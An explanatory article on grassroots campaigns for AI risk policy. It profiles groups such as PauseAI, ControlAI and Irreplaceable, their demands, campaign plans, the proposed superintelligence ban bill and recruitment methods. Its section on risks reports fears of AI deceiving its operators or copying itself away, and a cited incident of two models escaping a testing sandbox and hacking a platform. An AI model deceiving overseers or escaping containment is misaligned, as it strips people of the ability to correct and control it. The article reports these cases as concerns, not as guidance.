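# Grassroots advocacy for AI risk policy: how citizen groups organise campaigns and equip members to act

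## What grassroots AI risk advocacy is and who does it

In grassroots advocacy, ordinary citizens organise to change policy, rather than leaving it to paid lobbyists or experts alone. Since 2023, citizen groups have campaigned this way on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Their members write to lawmakers, march, hand out leaflets and recruit their neighbours. Their demands range from binding regulation to a pause in development to a ban on superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. Most of the groups are small, and several have formed since the start of 2026.

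### How it differs from other political work

Professionals do most of the political work on AI risk. Policy experts draft proposals and brief officials, and lobbyists do similar work for paying clients. Both give lawmakers information and arguments, while constituents (residents of the area a lawmaker represents) have influence because they can vote for or against that lawmaker.

Public communication differs from grassroots advocacy because it aims to change what people think, whether or not they then act. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley, California, where people who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change and tech tips got advice on telling their viewers that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. The two can overlap, though. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* campaign, led by online creators with more than 300 million subscribers, invites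 viewers to sign a call for a global slowdown through international agreements. It also collects each signer's postcode so that the signature can go to the representative for that district, which means that viewers who sign are, in a limited way, acting as constituents.

Grassroots campaigners distinguish mobilising from organising. Mobilising means getting many people to take an action, usually once and with little training. For example, 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* sets out the case for one bill so that supporters can phone Congress about it. Organising means developing members' skills, relationships and responsibility so that they can lead others. At Humans in Control, an American group, for instance, paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead their own teams. This is slow, and in 2026 the group's leaders said they could not yet tell whether volunteers would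 stay and build teams that keep going without close staff direction. Most groups do some of both, but the figures they publicise nearly always measure mobilising, because messages are much easier to count than leaders.

Some organisations fit more than one of these categories. ControlAI's *About Us* describes a non-profit whose staff develop legislation, make videos and influence policymakers, which is professional advocacy. But ControlAI also helps citizens send very large numbers of messages to their representatives, so it also belongs in an account of grassroots advocacy.

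### The risks these groups cite, and who disputes them

Loss of control is the central risk in most of these campaigns. Developers train frontier models rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and training can leave a model with aims that nobody intended and that are hard to detect. People can correct or switch off a weak system, but campaigners worry that a more capable one could prevent them, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself elsewhere. Campaigners now cite incidents as well as arguments. 5 Calls tells its callers that in July 2026 two of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped their testing sandbox (an isolated environment for trying out software) and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. Such an escape is far short of a takeover, but it is a failure to contain a real system.

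Extinction is the extreme form of the same worry. A superintelligence with aims of its own might kill people because they stand in its way, or because it uses the resources they live on for something else. The best-known expression of this fear is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from 2023 that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. People inside the industry have since gone further. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for a protest in October 2026, reprints a September post by Evan Hubinger, head of alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. The page also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that losing control of the future to AI is one of two ways in which progress could go very badly.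 The organisers picked quotations that suit their demand, but the fear is hard to dismiss as an outsider's fantasy when people with these jobs express it.

Misuse is when a person uses an AI system to do harm, which can happen even if the system hasn't gone rogue. Encode, an advocacy group that began among students, puts bioweapons first in its list of dangers. Concentration of power is the worry that whoever controls the most powerful systems will no longer need everyone else's cooperation. This is close to the main grievance of Irreplaceable, whose slogan is that the people, not tech company CEOs, should determine the future of AI.

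Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the risk of human extinction from AI. Yann LeCun has for years dismissed it as far-fetched, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for work on neural networks, both warn of it. Those who accept the risk also differ widely about its size and timing. Laiba Rehman, a volunteer profiled in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, believes that AI could cause human extinction within two years, a far shorter horizon than Hubinger's. Rehman has put an astrophysics degree on hold to try to prevent it.

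Other critics target the movement more than its argument. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, a headline item for the conservative site HotAir, Welborn (2026) treated a small protest as theatre. Campaigners also accuse their opponents of manufacturing support. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) alleged that someone is paying for networks of fake accounts that flood the platform X with posts against regulation, but conceded that nobody knows for sure who is behind them. It is useful to know whether support on either side is genuine, but that has no bearing on whether AI poses a real risk.

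### The constituency argument

The case for a grassroots movement rests on the claim that many politicians privately agree with advocates but do nothing because voters are not asking them to act.

PauseAI, the oldest of the groups that campaign for a pause, illustrates the claim with an imagined meeting. A policy expert gives a Member of the European Parliament an excellent briefing on catastrophic risk, and by the end she more or less believes it. But to act on it, she would have to use up political capital, oppose an industry whose investment her own government is seeking, and move before colleagues who would rather wait and see who ends up looking foolish. Her voters write to her about other things, so she returns to those. If many of her constituents had spent the previous six months telling her that they care about AI and will remember it at the next election, she could risk acting on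 the same briefing and could defend the decision to her colleagues.

Part of the argument is that a politician takes all the blame for being wrong alone but very little for being wrong along with many others. This makes an unusual opinion risky to voice even when it is correct. When many voters are visibly worried, the opinion becomes less unusual.

In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament, which eight members attended. By the group's account, one of them, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with its position but asked for more public support, saying she could not act without it. This is only weak evidence that politicians need public support to act, because it is a single remark reported by an organisation that raises money on the strength of that argument. Others have reached the same view from their own dealings with politicians. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, the founders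 of Torchbearer Community, were presenting technical concerns to political leaders when they concluded that lawmakers also needed to hear from everyday citizens. Wiblin adds that politicians have a further motive to act, because they dread being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about.

ControlAI's record in Britain is the hardest evidence to reconcile with this argument. Ben and Severin, two volunteers who surveyed the field in 2025, reported that ControlAI had sent unsolicited emails to members of both Houses of Parliament, talked to 70 of them, and persuaded 31 to take a public stand against the development of superintelligence. A team of about three policy advisers started with no contacts and within sixteen months had 125 signatures from several parties on a statement recognising the risk of extinction. So briefings by professionals can quickly win politicians' support in public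 as well as in private.

Signing a statement is far less politically risky than voting for a law that a rich industry opposes. ControlAI attributes its British support partly to the thousands of messages that members of the public sent.

PauseAI's organisers themselves raise another counterexample, the moratorium on human cloning, which governments agreed on without any strong constituency demanding it. They answer that companies and states had much less to gain from cloning than they now expect to gain from AI. The disagreement therefore depends on how hard the industry and rival governments will push back. Good briefings may be enough if they push lightly, but a lawmaker convinced only by briefings will probably give way if they push as hard as PauseAI expects.

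### What polls show about concern and about salience

The public concern that a grassroots movement would need is already widespread, at least in rich democracies. Citing a poll covered by the Associated Press, Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote in November 2026 that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast and want their governments to put careful development first, even if it shrinks the American lead over China. But an Edelman poll from November 2025 found that 87% of people in China trusted AI, against 32% in the United States. People who trust AI in general may still fear a particular catastrophe, but the gap is a problem for anyone hoping that public pressure will produce a worldwide agreement.

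Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, not which side they take. To measure it, pollsters have to ask people to rank issues or name the one that will decide their vote. Asking whether AI is moving too fast does not measure salience, because someone can answer yes and still vote based on food prices.

Campaigners give conflicting assessments of how salient AI risk is. Wiblin thinks it would have to be a country's top priority, or perhaps its second or third, before a government would stop the race, and that it isn't at present. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, written five days later, garrison (2026) argues that aggressive regulation of AI companies is now popular and salient enough that support from one party's politicians would not turn the other side against it. The evidence is an analogy with tariffs, on which President Trump retreated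 under intensely partisan criticism because the policy was unpopular. Neither writer ranks issues by salience, and they may disagree less than they seem to, since an issue can matter enough to survive a partisan fight and still fall well short of the level at which a government would halt an industry.

### From 2023 to the end of 2026

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023, starting with a server on the chat platform Discord. Recruits met in weekly online calls. Individual volunteers then started groups in their own countries by leafleting or contacting policymakers, and some of these groups grew into national chapters. The groups were fragile, and some ended when one or two people moved away or got busy.

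The field was still small in 2025. Ben and Severin's survey that year named six organisations that a newcomer could join, including ControlAI, PauseAI, the separate PauseAI US, and StopAI, which is built around civil disobedience. Ben and Severin judged most of the six to be in their early stages. Leahy and Alfour launched Torchbearer Community the same year.

Grassroots activity picked up in 2026. Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January. In February, about 300 people marched through London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta, in what PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest up to then. In March, protesters rallied outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* opens with that rally and argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026),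 from the same month, shows such a base beginning to form, at least in its endorsements, which come from PauseAI and ControlAI as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

Campaigning increased further in the summer and autumn. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, recorded hundreds of people walking between the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched Irreplaceable in August. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives, and British volunteers held an emergency protest in response. Irreplaceable held a national walkout on 20 October across 50 American cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists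 Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). At the end of November, Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposed a new group called Firebell, whose members would join by endorsing a statement that AI is an emergency and then spread the word in any way they liked, including with bells.

It is harder to say how much the number of active people has grown. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen people at a September rally, and KQED reported the same number at the October walkout outside OpenAI's office. The walkout had many other sites, so San Francisco's turnout is a poor guide to the national total. Still, two dozen is a small crowd for the city where the industry is most visible, and hundreds had marched there three months earlier.

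### The main groups

*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) is the fullest directory of the field. The groups wrote most of its entries themselves, and nobody independently verified their claims. Gates is also a participant in the field, as the founder of Humans in Control. The table below calls for similar caution because most of the sizes, other than crowd estimates, are the groups' own counts. A dash marks a missing figure.

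| Group | Started | Country | Demand | Main tactic | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | 2023 | International | A pause under a binding treaty | National chapters, emails to representatives, marches | More than 15 national groups; about 200 volunteer applications a month |
| PauseAI US | Separate body by 2025 | United States | A pause | Local groups and contact with Congress | – |
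| PauseAI UK | Active by 2025 | United Kingdom | A pause | Marches and open letters | About 300 at the joint London march of February 2026 |
| ControlAI | Lawmaker campaign since December 2024 | United Kingdom and United States | A ban on developing superintelligence | Staff briefings backed by constituents' messages | 125 British lawmakers signed its statement; over 195,000 messages to American officials |
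| Torchbearer Community | 2025 | International | Laws against extinction risk from AI | Online tools for small actions, local groups | More than 1,500 users of its MicroCommit tool |
| Stop the AI Race | Active by mid-2026 | United States | An end to the race between AI companies | Rallies at company offices and industry events | Hundreds in July 2026, about two dozen in September |
| StopAI | Active by 2025 | United States | A permanent ban, not a pause | Civil disobedience | – |
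| Humans in Control | January 2026 | United States | Safeguards now; later a verifiable treaty against uncontrollable AI | Volunteer teams aimed at the 2028 presidential primaries | Presentations in several states |
| Irreplaceable | August 2026 | United States | A freeze on AI development | Walkouts with partner organisations | 18 listed partners; 50 cities and campuses in October 2026 |

Several groups in the table are connected. Leahy co-founded Torchbearer Community and also directs ControlAI's American work, while Alfour helped to found ControlAI. Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race are both partners in Irreplaceable's walkout. Some of the groups' numbers probably overlap too. Torchbearer Community reports 140,000 messages to lawmakers, sent together with ControlAI. Many of these may also be in ControlAI's own total, so adding the two figures could exaggerate the pressure on lawmakers.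 PauseAI and PauseAI US, despite their shared name, have different leaders and approaches, so praise or blame for one does not automatically apply to the other.

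## Choosing a demand and writing a campaign plan

The groups in the table above want different things, but each has to turn its goal into tasks that a volunteer can do on a weekday evening. An organiser does this with a campaign plan, picking a decision that somebody has the power to make and then working backwards to the calls, letters and meetings that might bring it about. In its guide for local organisers, PauseAI warns that starting to act without a plan is a common mistake.

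### From a goal to a list of tasks

The plan begins with a goal, the change the group ultimately wants. The organiser then identifies a decision-maker who could bring that change closer and settles on a demand, the specific decision the group wants from that person. In the strategy, the organiser explains why the decision-maker might agree. The tactics are the actions members will take, each with a number where possible. Finally, the organiser checks that every tactic leads to the goal.

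PauseAI's guide contains a sample plan for an American volunteer. It runs the goal, the decision-maker and the demand together in one sentence, but they are easier to examine separately:

| Step | Sample plan |
|---|---|
| Goal | An international treaty that establishes a moratorium on frontier AI development |
| Decision-makers | The volunteer's own representative and two senators |
| Demand | Public support for the treaty |
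| Strategy | Make AI risk visible to the public and put direct pressure on elected officials |
| Tactics and targets | 10 op-eds and letters to the editor in local newspapers; 50 phone calls and 50 letters from constituents; public talks and protests that attract the media; meetings with congressional offices |
| The organiser's own jobs | Recruit volunteers, delegate tasks, plan events, schedule the meetings |

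These decision-makers are a sensible choice because the volunteers are their constituents. But presidents negotiate treaties and only the Senate votes on them, so a member of the House can do little more than add to the pressure on presidents and senators. The demand is workable mainly because it is small. A lawmaker could announce support on the afternoon of the meeting, and the group would know at once that it had succeeded. PauseAI also lists "raising awareness of AI risks in your community" as a possible goal. This is much harder to plan for because it requires no decision from anyone, and a group could pursue it for years without knowing whether it was making progress.

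PauseAI's guide illustrates the final check with alliances. An organiser who plans to win over an elected official by befriending community groups should be able to explain how those groups would reach the official. A union branch whose members live in the district might send some of them to meet the official, but a branch two districts away has no such route. The guide also tells organisers to count the hours they can spare each week and to be honest about their weaknesses, so that they can look for volunteers who make up for them.

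The numbers in the sample plan make it concrete, but the number of calls is the wrong thing to measure. The target is 50 calls to three offices, or about 17 each if divided evenly. Ten volunteers, the team size PauseAI uses as an example elsewhere in the guide, could make 60 calls by ringing each office twice, without persuading anyone outside the group. A target for the number of different constituents who call would be harder to meet this way. The plan also has no deadline and no place to record what the offices answered.

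### The assumption that visible pressure works

PauseAI says its sample plan assumes that officials are more likely to respond to highly visible causes with substantial public pressure. It offers no evidence for this in the plan.

Public agreement alone has not been enough. Sanders has cited polling in which 97% of Americans wanted AI safety to be subject to rules, according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*. Yet Congress had done little to rein in the industry by September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). This doesn't refute PauseAI's assumption, which is about pressure, such as phone calls, rather than agreement in polls.

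The assumption is most believable when the request is easy to grant. ControlAI's British signatures, which it credits partly to messages from the public, are consistent with this. The assumption is less believable for the sample plan, because seventeen calls are unlikely to look like substantial public pressure to a senator who represents millions of people. They might count for more with a House member, especially if the callers all make the same request in the same week. A group that relies on the plan is therefore assuming that the articles, events and meetings will make a small number of calls seem like the start of wider public pressure.

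### Regulation, a pause or a ban

Binding regulation is the mildest demand in use. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* calls for "binding regulations on Big AI", including a legal wall against developing AI that puts humans and the planet at risk. The 97% figure supports this demand better than any other, but the demand is weak because people can agree to rules while wanting very different ones, from warning labels on chatbots to measures that prevent extinction. A lawmaker can also agree and then vote for a very weak law. Supporters can reply that a broad demand brings in people who would never march for a moratorium, and that the details can come later in a bill. That is reasonable for a national coalition, but a volunteer preparing to meet a congressional aide already needs the details.

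A pause is a more definite demand. In the sample plan, PauseAI calls for "an international treaty establishing a moratorium on frontier AI development". In the same guide, a model letter to climate groups asks for a moratorium on "human-level" AI, and a model email to professors mentions only policies to curb "dangerous and unethical misuses". Campaigners ordinarily adapt their reasons to the audience, but here the demand itself changes. A student who answered the email might be surprised to learn at the first meeting that the group wants to halt the industry.

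Campaigners use "pause", "moratorium" and "freeze" more or less interchangeably, so a lawmaker can learn very little from the name. The condition for ending the halt matters more. PauseAI wants the halt to last until people know how to make powerful AI safe. That is a scientific condition, and nobody can say when it will be met, if ever. Other proposals set political conditions. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) proposed to freeze the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Congress could pass such laws while the scientific problem remained unsolved. Irreplaceable called its October protest a walkout to "freeze AI", but its long-term plan asks politicians to endorse only "a slowdown".

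There is little polling on a pause. Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, a petition that people can sign by text message, claims that voters across the spectrum support one but gives no figure. The poll that Wiblin cited comes closer to measuring support for a pause, but its majorities preferred careful development, which could mean much less than a halt.

A ban on superintelligence is narrower and more final, because it would leave most AI alone but permanently rule out one kind. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* says, "We must coordinate to prevent superintelligent AI from being created by anyone, anywhere." More than 30 Canadian lawmakers have joined the British ones in supporting ControlAI's campaign, but some of its prominent supporters ask for less than a ban. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, calls in her endorsement for an international agreement that includes the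 risks of superintelligence, which need not be a ban. Campaigners also can't cite the 97% as support for a ban, because the people surveyed were asked about rules.

Critics of a ban usually object that nobody can say exactly what it would cover. ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, which conveys the idea but would be hard for a court to apply.

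### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

One bill to turn the demand into law is already before Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

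*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Anthropic, for example, said in 2023 that it would pause scaling new models or delay their release if the technology outpaced its safeguards. The framing is shrewd because it makes a drastic law look like enforcement of something the industry had already accepted.

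The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more calculations. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that a system would count as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

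The definition seems to have changed in September. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released with the announcement, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Stan, Roll Call and the Associated Press all described the introduced bill as covering systems that exceed human performance, without mentioning those that match it. The difference matters a great deal because AI that merely matches people is roughly what the industry calls artificial general intelligence, and on the day of the announcement OpenAI's president said the company's newest model could be powerful enough to qualify.

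The most serious criticism of the text concerns a different clause, which would outlaw any system that shows even one of six "precursor" characteristics, or traits that could lead to superintelligence. These include the capacity to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction, modify its own functions, and automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, pointed out that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to automate research. On that description, the bill would make it a crime to develop, possess, fund or deploy systems that the leading companies already have. The criminal penalties would also apply to people who broke the law recklessly rather than intentionally.

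Supporters have an answer to the general complaint about vagueness. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, another petition, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who notes that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. The petition adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This is a good reply to someone who demands a perfect definition, but it does not address Reason's objection that the list of precursors is clear enough to catch existing products. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. A volunteer who asks a lawmaker to cosponsor it should still expect to be asked whether it would ban the chatbot on the lawmaker's phone, and the sponsors have not made that question easy to answer.

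Some employees of AI companies back the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a Google DeepMind engineer who was not speaking for the company. Outside the AI safety movement, the environmental group Food & Water Watch has a petition, *Congress*, asking members of Congress to pass it. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to confront the risks of superintelligence, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, saying a more measured approach was necessary.

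The bill (H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate) was unlikely to pass from the start. If it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In November, Casar proposed a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and suggested that it might attract Republican votes. But when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the larger bill, which, as Reason noted, does not define recursive self-improvement.

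### China, enforcement and lost benefits

Competition with China is the objection that campaigners for a pause or a ban meet most often. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." Opponents of the data centre moratorium made the same point, and Democrats among them called the moratorium "China First" and "idiocy". Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair argument against self-regulation, but it does not address the objection that China could continue while American companies stopped.

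ControlAI has a stronger reply, which is that no method exists to control a superintelligence and that one built anywhere could cause human extinction. If that is true, no country gains by building one first. But it also means that a ban in one country is not enough, so the case relies heavily on an international agreement. The Sanders and Casar bill would make such agreements a goal of American policy and would use export controls in the meantime. An official who thinks that whoever builds a superintelligence first could control it will probably still want to race.

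Enforcement is hard for a similar reason. At home, a department could inspect large data centres and prosecute companies. The 10²⁵ threshold would help, because inspectors can estimate how much computing a training run used more easily than they can judge how dangerous the resulting system is. But better methods can produce a capable system with less computing, which weakens the threshold. Abroad, inspectors would need access that governments may refuse. Representative Ro Khanna has asked for a more modest agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. That might be easier to negotiate than a ban, which would need inspections anyway.

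Critics also worry that a pause would delay benefits. Casar answers that he is excited by the prospect of medical breakthroughs and that the bill would leave many systems alone. This answer is adequate for existing tools below the threshold. But some benefits might come only from more capable systems, and campaigners have to argue openly that delaying those benefits is justified.

### The case for a simple demand: the nuclear freeze

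Many campaigners model their demand on the American movement to freeze the nuclear arms race. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) recounts how it began in 1980 with a four-page manifesto by Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT. Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union should together stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. Earlier campaigns had opposed one weapon at a time. Forsberg thought most people avoided those campaigns because the arguments were technical and the measures unilateral. A freeze needed little explanation, and the Soviets would have to stop too.

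The same year, Randy Kehler and other peace activists put a freeze proposition on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59% of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan carried in the presidential election. Similar propositions later passed almost everywhere they appeared, in votes covering about a third of the American electorate. In June 1982, an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York, then the largest protest in American history. Lovely reports that Henry Maar, in his history of the movement, credits the idea's simplicity with opening a debate that technical experts had dominated, and names religious groups as the movement's most important backers.

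The nuclear freeze campaign is strong evidence that a simple, two-sided demand can spread quickly, but it had much less effect on policy. In 1983 the House passed a non-binding freeze resolution and the Senate rejected one. Reagan opposed the freeze throughout, new American missiles began arriving in Western Europe that autumn, and the two superpowers never agreed to a freeze. In 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did sign a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues that public pressure pushed Reagan towards arms control, while other historians give more weight to Gorbachev and to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons.

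Massachusetts districts that approved the freeze also preferred the presidential candidate who became its chief opponent. Salience is again the problem, because people can sincerely support a proposal and still choose their president for other reasons. PauseAI's proposed treaty would bind other countries as well, which was Forsberg's best idea. But a trained AI model is a file that somebody can copy, so it is easier to hide than missiles or test explosions.

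### Irreplaceable's plan to 2030

Irreplaceable has published a plan that covers a much longer period than PauseAI's sample plan. In 2026 it intends to build a base of people already angry about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and the effects of AI on children. In 2027 it wants to bring labour, consumer, child safety and climate organisations together with teachers, nurses and faith leaders to write a shared federal agenda. In 2028, a presidential election year, it plans to press every politician to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown". In 2029 it wants a new president and Congress to pass federal legislation within their first hundred days. It aims to have binding regulations in force by 1 January 2030.

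The plan fits the political calendar well. A movement that makes AI matter in the 2028 primaries could extract promises when candidates most need support, and it would have a deadline for holding them to those promises. Unlike PauseAI's sample plan, which has quantities without dates, Irreplaceable's sets dates, but it gives almost no quantities. Its goal is to bring in "millions of people", with no yearly targets, so an outsider could not easily tell in 2027 whether it was on course. The last stage also leaves very little time. If a law passed at the end of the hundred days, officials would have about eight months to write the rules, and companies could use that time to fight them.

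The more fundamental objection is that Irreplaceable's rules may come too late to prevent superintelligence, which ControlAI warns could arrive before 2030. There is some evidence that progress is speeding up. Reason cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. That doesn't establish when superintelligence will arrive, but a plan whose first binding rules come more than three years after its launch leaves little room for error.

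Irreplaceable could reply that a movement cannot pass a law before it has the votes, and that a hurried campaign would probably win a weak law. The nuclear freeze supports the case for taking time, since seven years passed between Forsberg's manifesto and the missile treaty. But a group with a long plan can still make a demand in the early years. Congress could vote in 2027 on something as narrow as Casar's skinny bill, and a group could campaign for it while building towards 2028.

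## Recruiting volunteers and matching requests to their level of concern

One organiser can't produce all the calls, letters and articles in PauseAI's sample plan. The organiser has to find volunteers and give each of them a task that suits how worried they are and how much time they have.

### Where volunteers come from

PauseAI tells new organisers to begin with people they already know. In its experience, friends, classmates and colleagues often make the best volunteers, and a personal request is the most effective way to get someone to act. Friends already trust the organiser and may enjoy socialising after the meeting. Wiblin similarly argues that people work out which views are reasonable by listening to smart people they trust. A worried person who keeps quiet at home is therefore wasting some influence. But an organiser has a limited number of friends, and they tend to resemble the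 organiser. A group made up only of software engineers will not convince a lawmaker that the whole district is worried.

Volunteers can reach strangers by handing out leaflets or running a stall. In a busy place, one volunteer can talk to dozens of people in a few hours, and a stall is more visible than someone holding leaflets. Most passers-by will have thought little about AI risk, so the leaflet needs to include the date of an upcoming event as well as an argument. When a session goes badly, PauseAI suggests checking whether the pitch was weak and whether the street was busy enough.

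Organisers can recruit from existing groups, whose members already volunteer for a cause. PauseAI recommends climate groups, which are used to thinking about threats to civilisation, and unions, which may worry about automation. It also suggests local chapters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The organiser writes to the group's leader, explains why the members might care, and asks for something specific, such as a message to the volunteer list or a slot at the next meeting. Getting a slot usually takes several emails. The members are experienced but busy, and a group leader may not welcome a visitor who seems to be poaching them.

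Campaigns can reach some activists in large numbers through newsletters and podcasts. In *Chop Wood, Carry Water 9/10*, an issue of a daily list of political actions, Craven (2026) wrote that an article about AI ending humanity had "sent me into a spin", and put AI first among that day's topics. Later that month, The Practivist Pod hosted Connor Leahy of ControlAI for *Safeguarding AI with Connor Leahy*. Audiences like these already know what a call to Congress is. But the podcast's hosts both run groups that work for the Democrats, so a campaign that recruits mainly through such shows will have too few volunteers whom Republican lawmakers want to please.

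At universities, one email to a professor can reach a whole class. PauseAI suggests trying computer science and political science departments, and courses on AI law or AI and society. Students are often eager, but they graduate and move away. A campus event may also attract few of them. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of an evening talk at Harvard that a local bookshop had helped to publicise. Of the 89 people whose before and after answers they could match, four were undergraduates and 13 were retired. About half worked outside academia. An organiser who wants students probably has to go to their classes and societies. A bookshop might be a good place to look for voters who are free on weekdays.

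Online video has the greatest reach and can explain far more than a leaflet. Wiblin recommends sending episodes of *The Ezra Klein Show* and the animated channel *Kurzgesagt* to people who are starting to worry. But a local group needs people in one town, and video viewers are widely scattered. PauseAI therefore advises groups to keep pages on the main social networks and fill them with local events.

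An event also gives people a first task. At PauseAI's model teach-in, guests hear a presentation and then write to their representatives by hand, using envelopes and stamps the hosts provide. PauseAI's organisers also suggest writing letters after a documentary screening. They have learned to give directions inside the building, because "a surprising number of new members will just give up" if they can't find the table.

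### The pitch and the specific request

PauseAI teaches a six-part pitch that speakers can lengthen or shorten to fit the occasion. The right-hand column below applies the pitch to an imaginary meeting of a hospital workers' union.

| Part | What the speaker covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Who they are and why they decided to act | "I'm a nurse here, and I joined after reading what AI researchers say about their own work." |
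| Problem | What is wrong, and why this audience should care | Companies want to build AI that outperforms people at every job, and safety experts do not know how to control it |
| Solution | The change that would fix the problem | A global moratorium on frontier AI development |
| Strategy | How the group expects to get it | Public support, and meetings with elected officials |
| Urgency | Why it can't wait | More capable systems will be harder to stop |
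| Call to action | What the listener can do immediately | "We meet in the library on Saturday at two. Will you come?" |

Speakers adapt how they describe the problem to the audience. For a union, PauseAI would say more about jobs. But job loss alone does not justify a global moratorium, so the speaker still has to explain the danger of losing control of AI, even if that topic is less comfortable. Otherwise, union members may agree about the problem but not about the moratorium.

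The urgency part needs regular updating. In PauseAI's example, the speaker says that human-level AI might be only a few years away. That could sound out of date now that OpenAI's president has suggested that the company's newest model may count as human-level.

PauseAI also has a rule that recruitment through any channel should include "a clear ask", such as an invitation to a welcome meeting at the library at seven the next evening. "Get involved" is a much weaker request because a person can agree to it and then do nothing, without either side noticing. When the request has a time and a place, the person has to decide whether to go, and the organiser can see whether they came.

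### The ladder of engagement

A ladder of engagement is a sequence of requests that rise in effort. PauseAI's *Take action* lists a typical range, from signing a petition to joining a team to starting a local community where none exists. Someone unwilling to run a group today might sign a petition now, come to a meeting next month and run a group next year. Along the way, they gain skills and friends, and the organiser learns who follows through.

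People who sign a petition don't automatically go on to do more, and many feel that they have done their part. *Kevin started a Human Ripple. Will you keep it going?*, a page by the campaigning organisation Ekō, tells visitors that a named friend has signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* and asks them to sign it and pass it on. By September 2026 the count stood at 340,000, against a target of a million. Naming the friend is a clever way to make a very small request personal. But passing the declaration on is about as easy as signing it, so the signers are not yet much closer to ringing a lawmaker, and somebody still has to ask them to do something harder.

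The most concerned volunteers don't always have the most free time. PauseAI sorts its actions by time, from five minutes (sharing posts) and an hour (flyering or writing letters) to five hours (protests and meetings with politicians) and five days a week (developing strategy). The table below adds the level of concern and draws on actions that Wiblin recommends. Neither PauseAI nor Wiblin groups people this way, so the placements are a matter of judgement.

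| Time available | Curious | Worried | Alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | Follow the group's posts | Share a post or sign a petition | Tell a group chat how their views changed and why |
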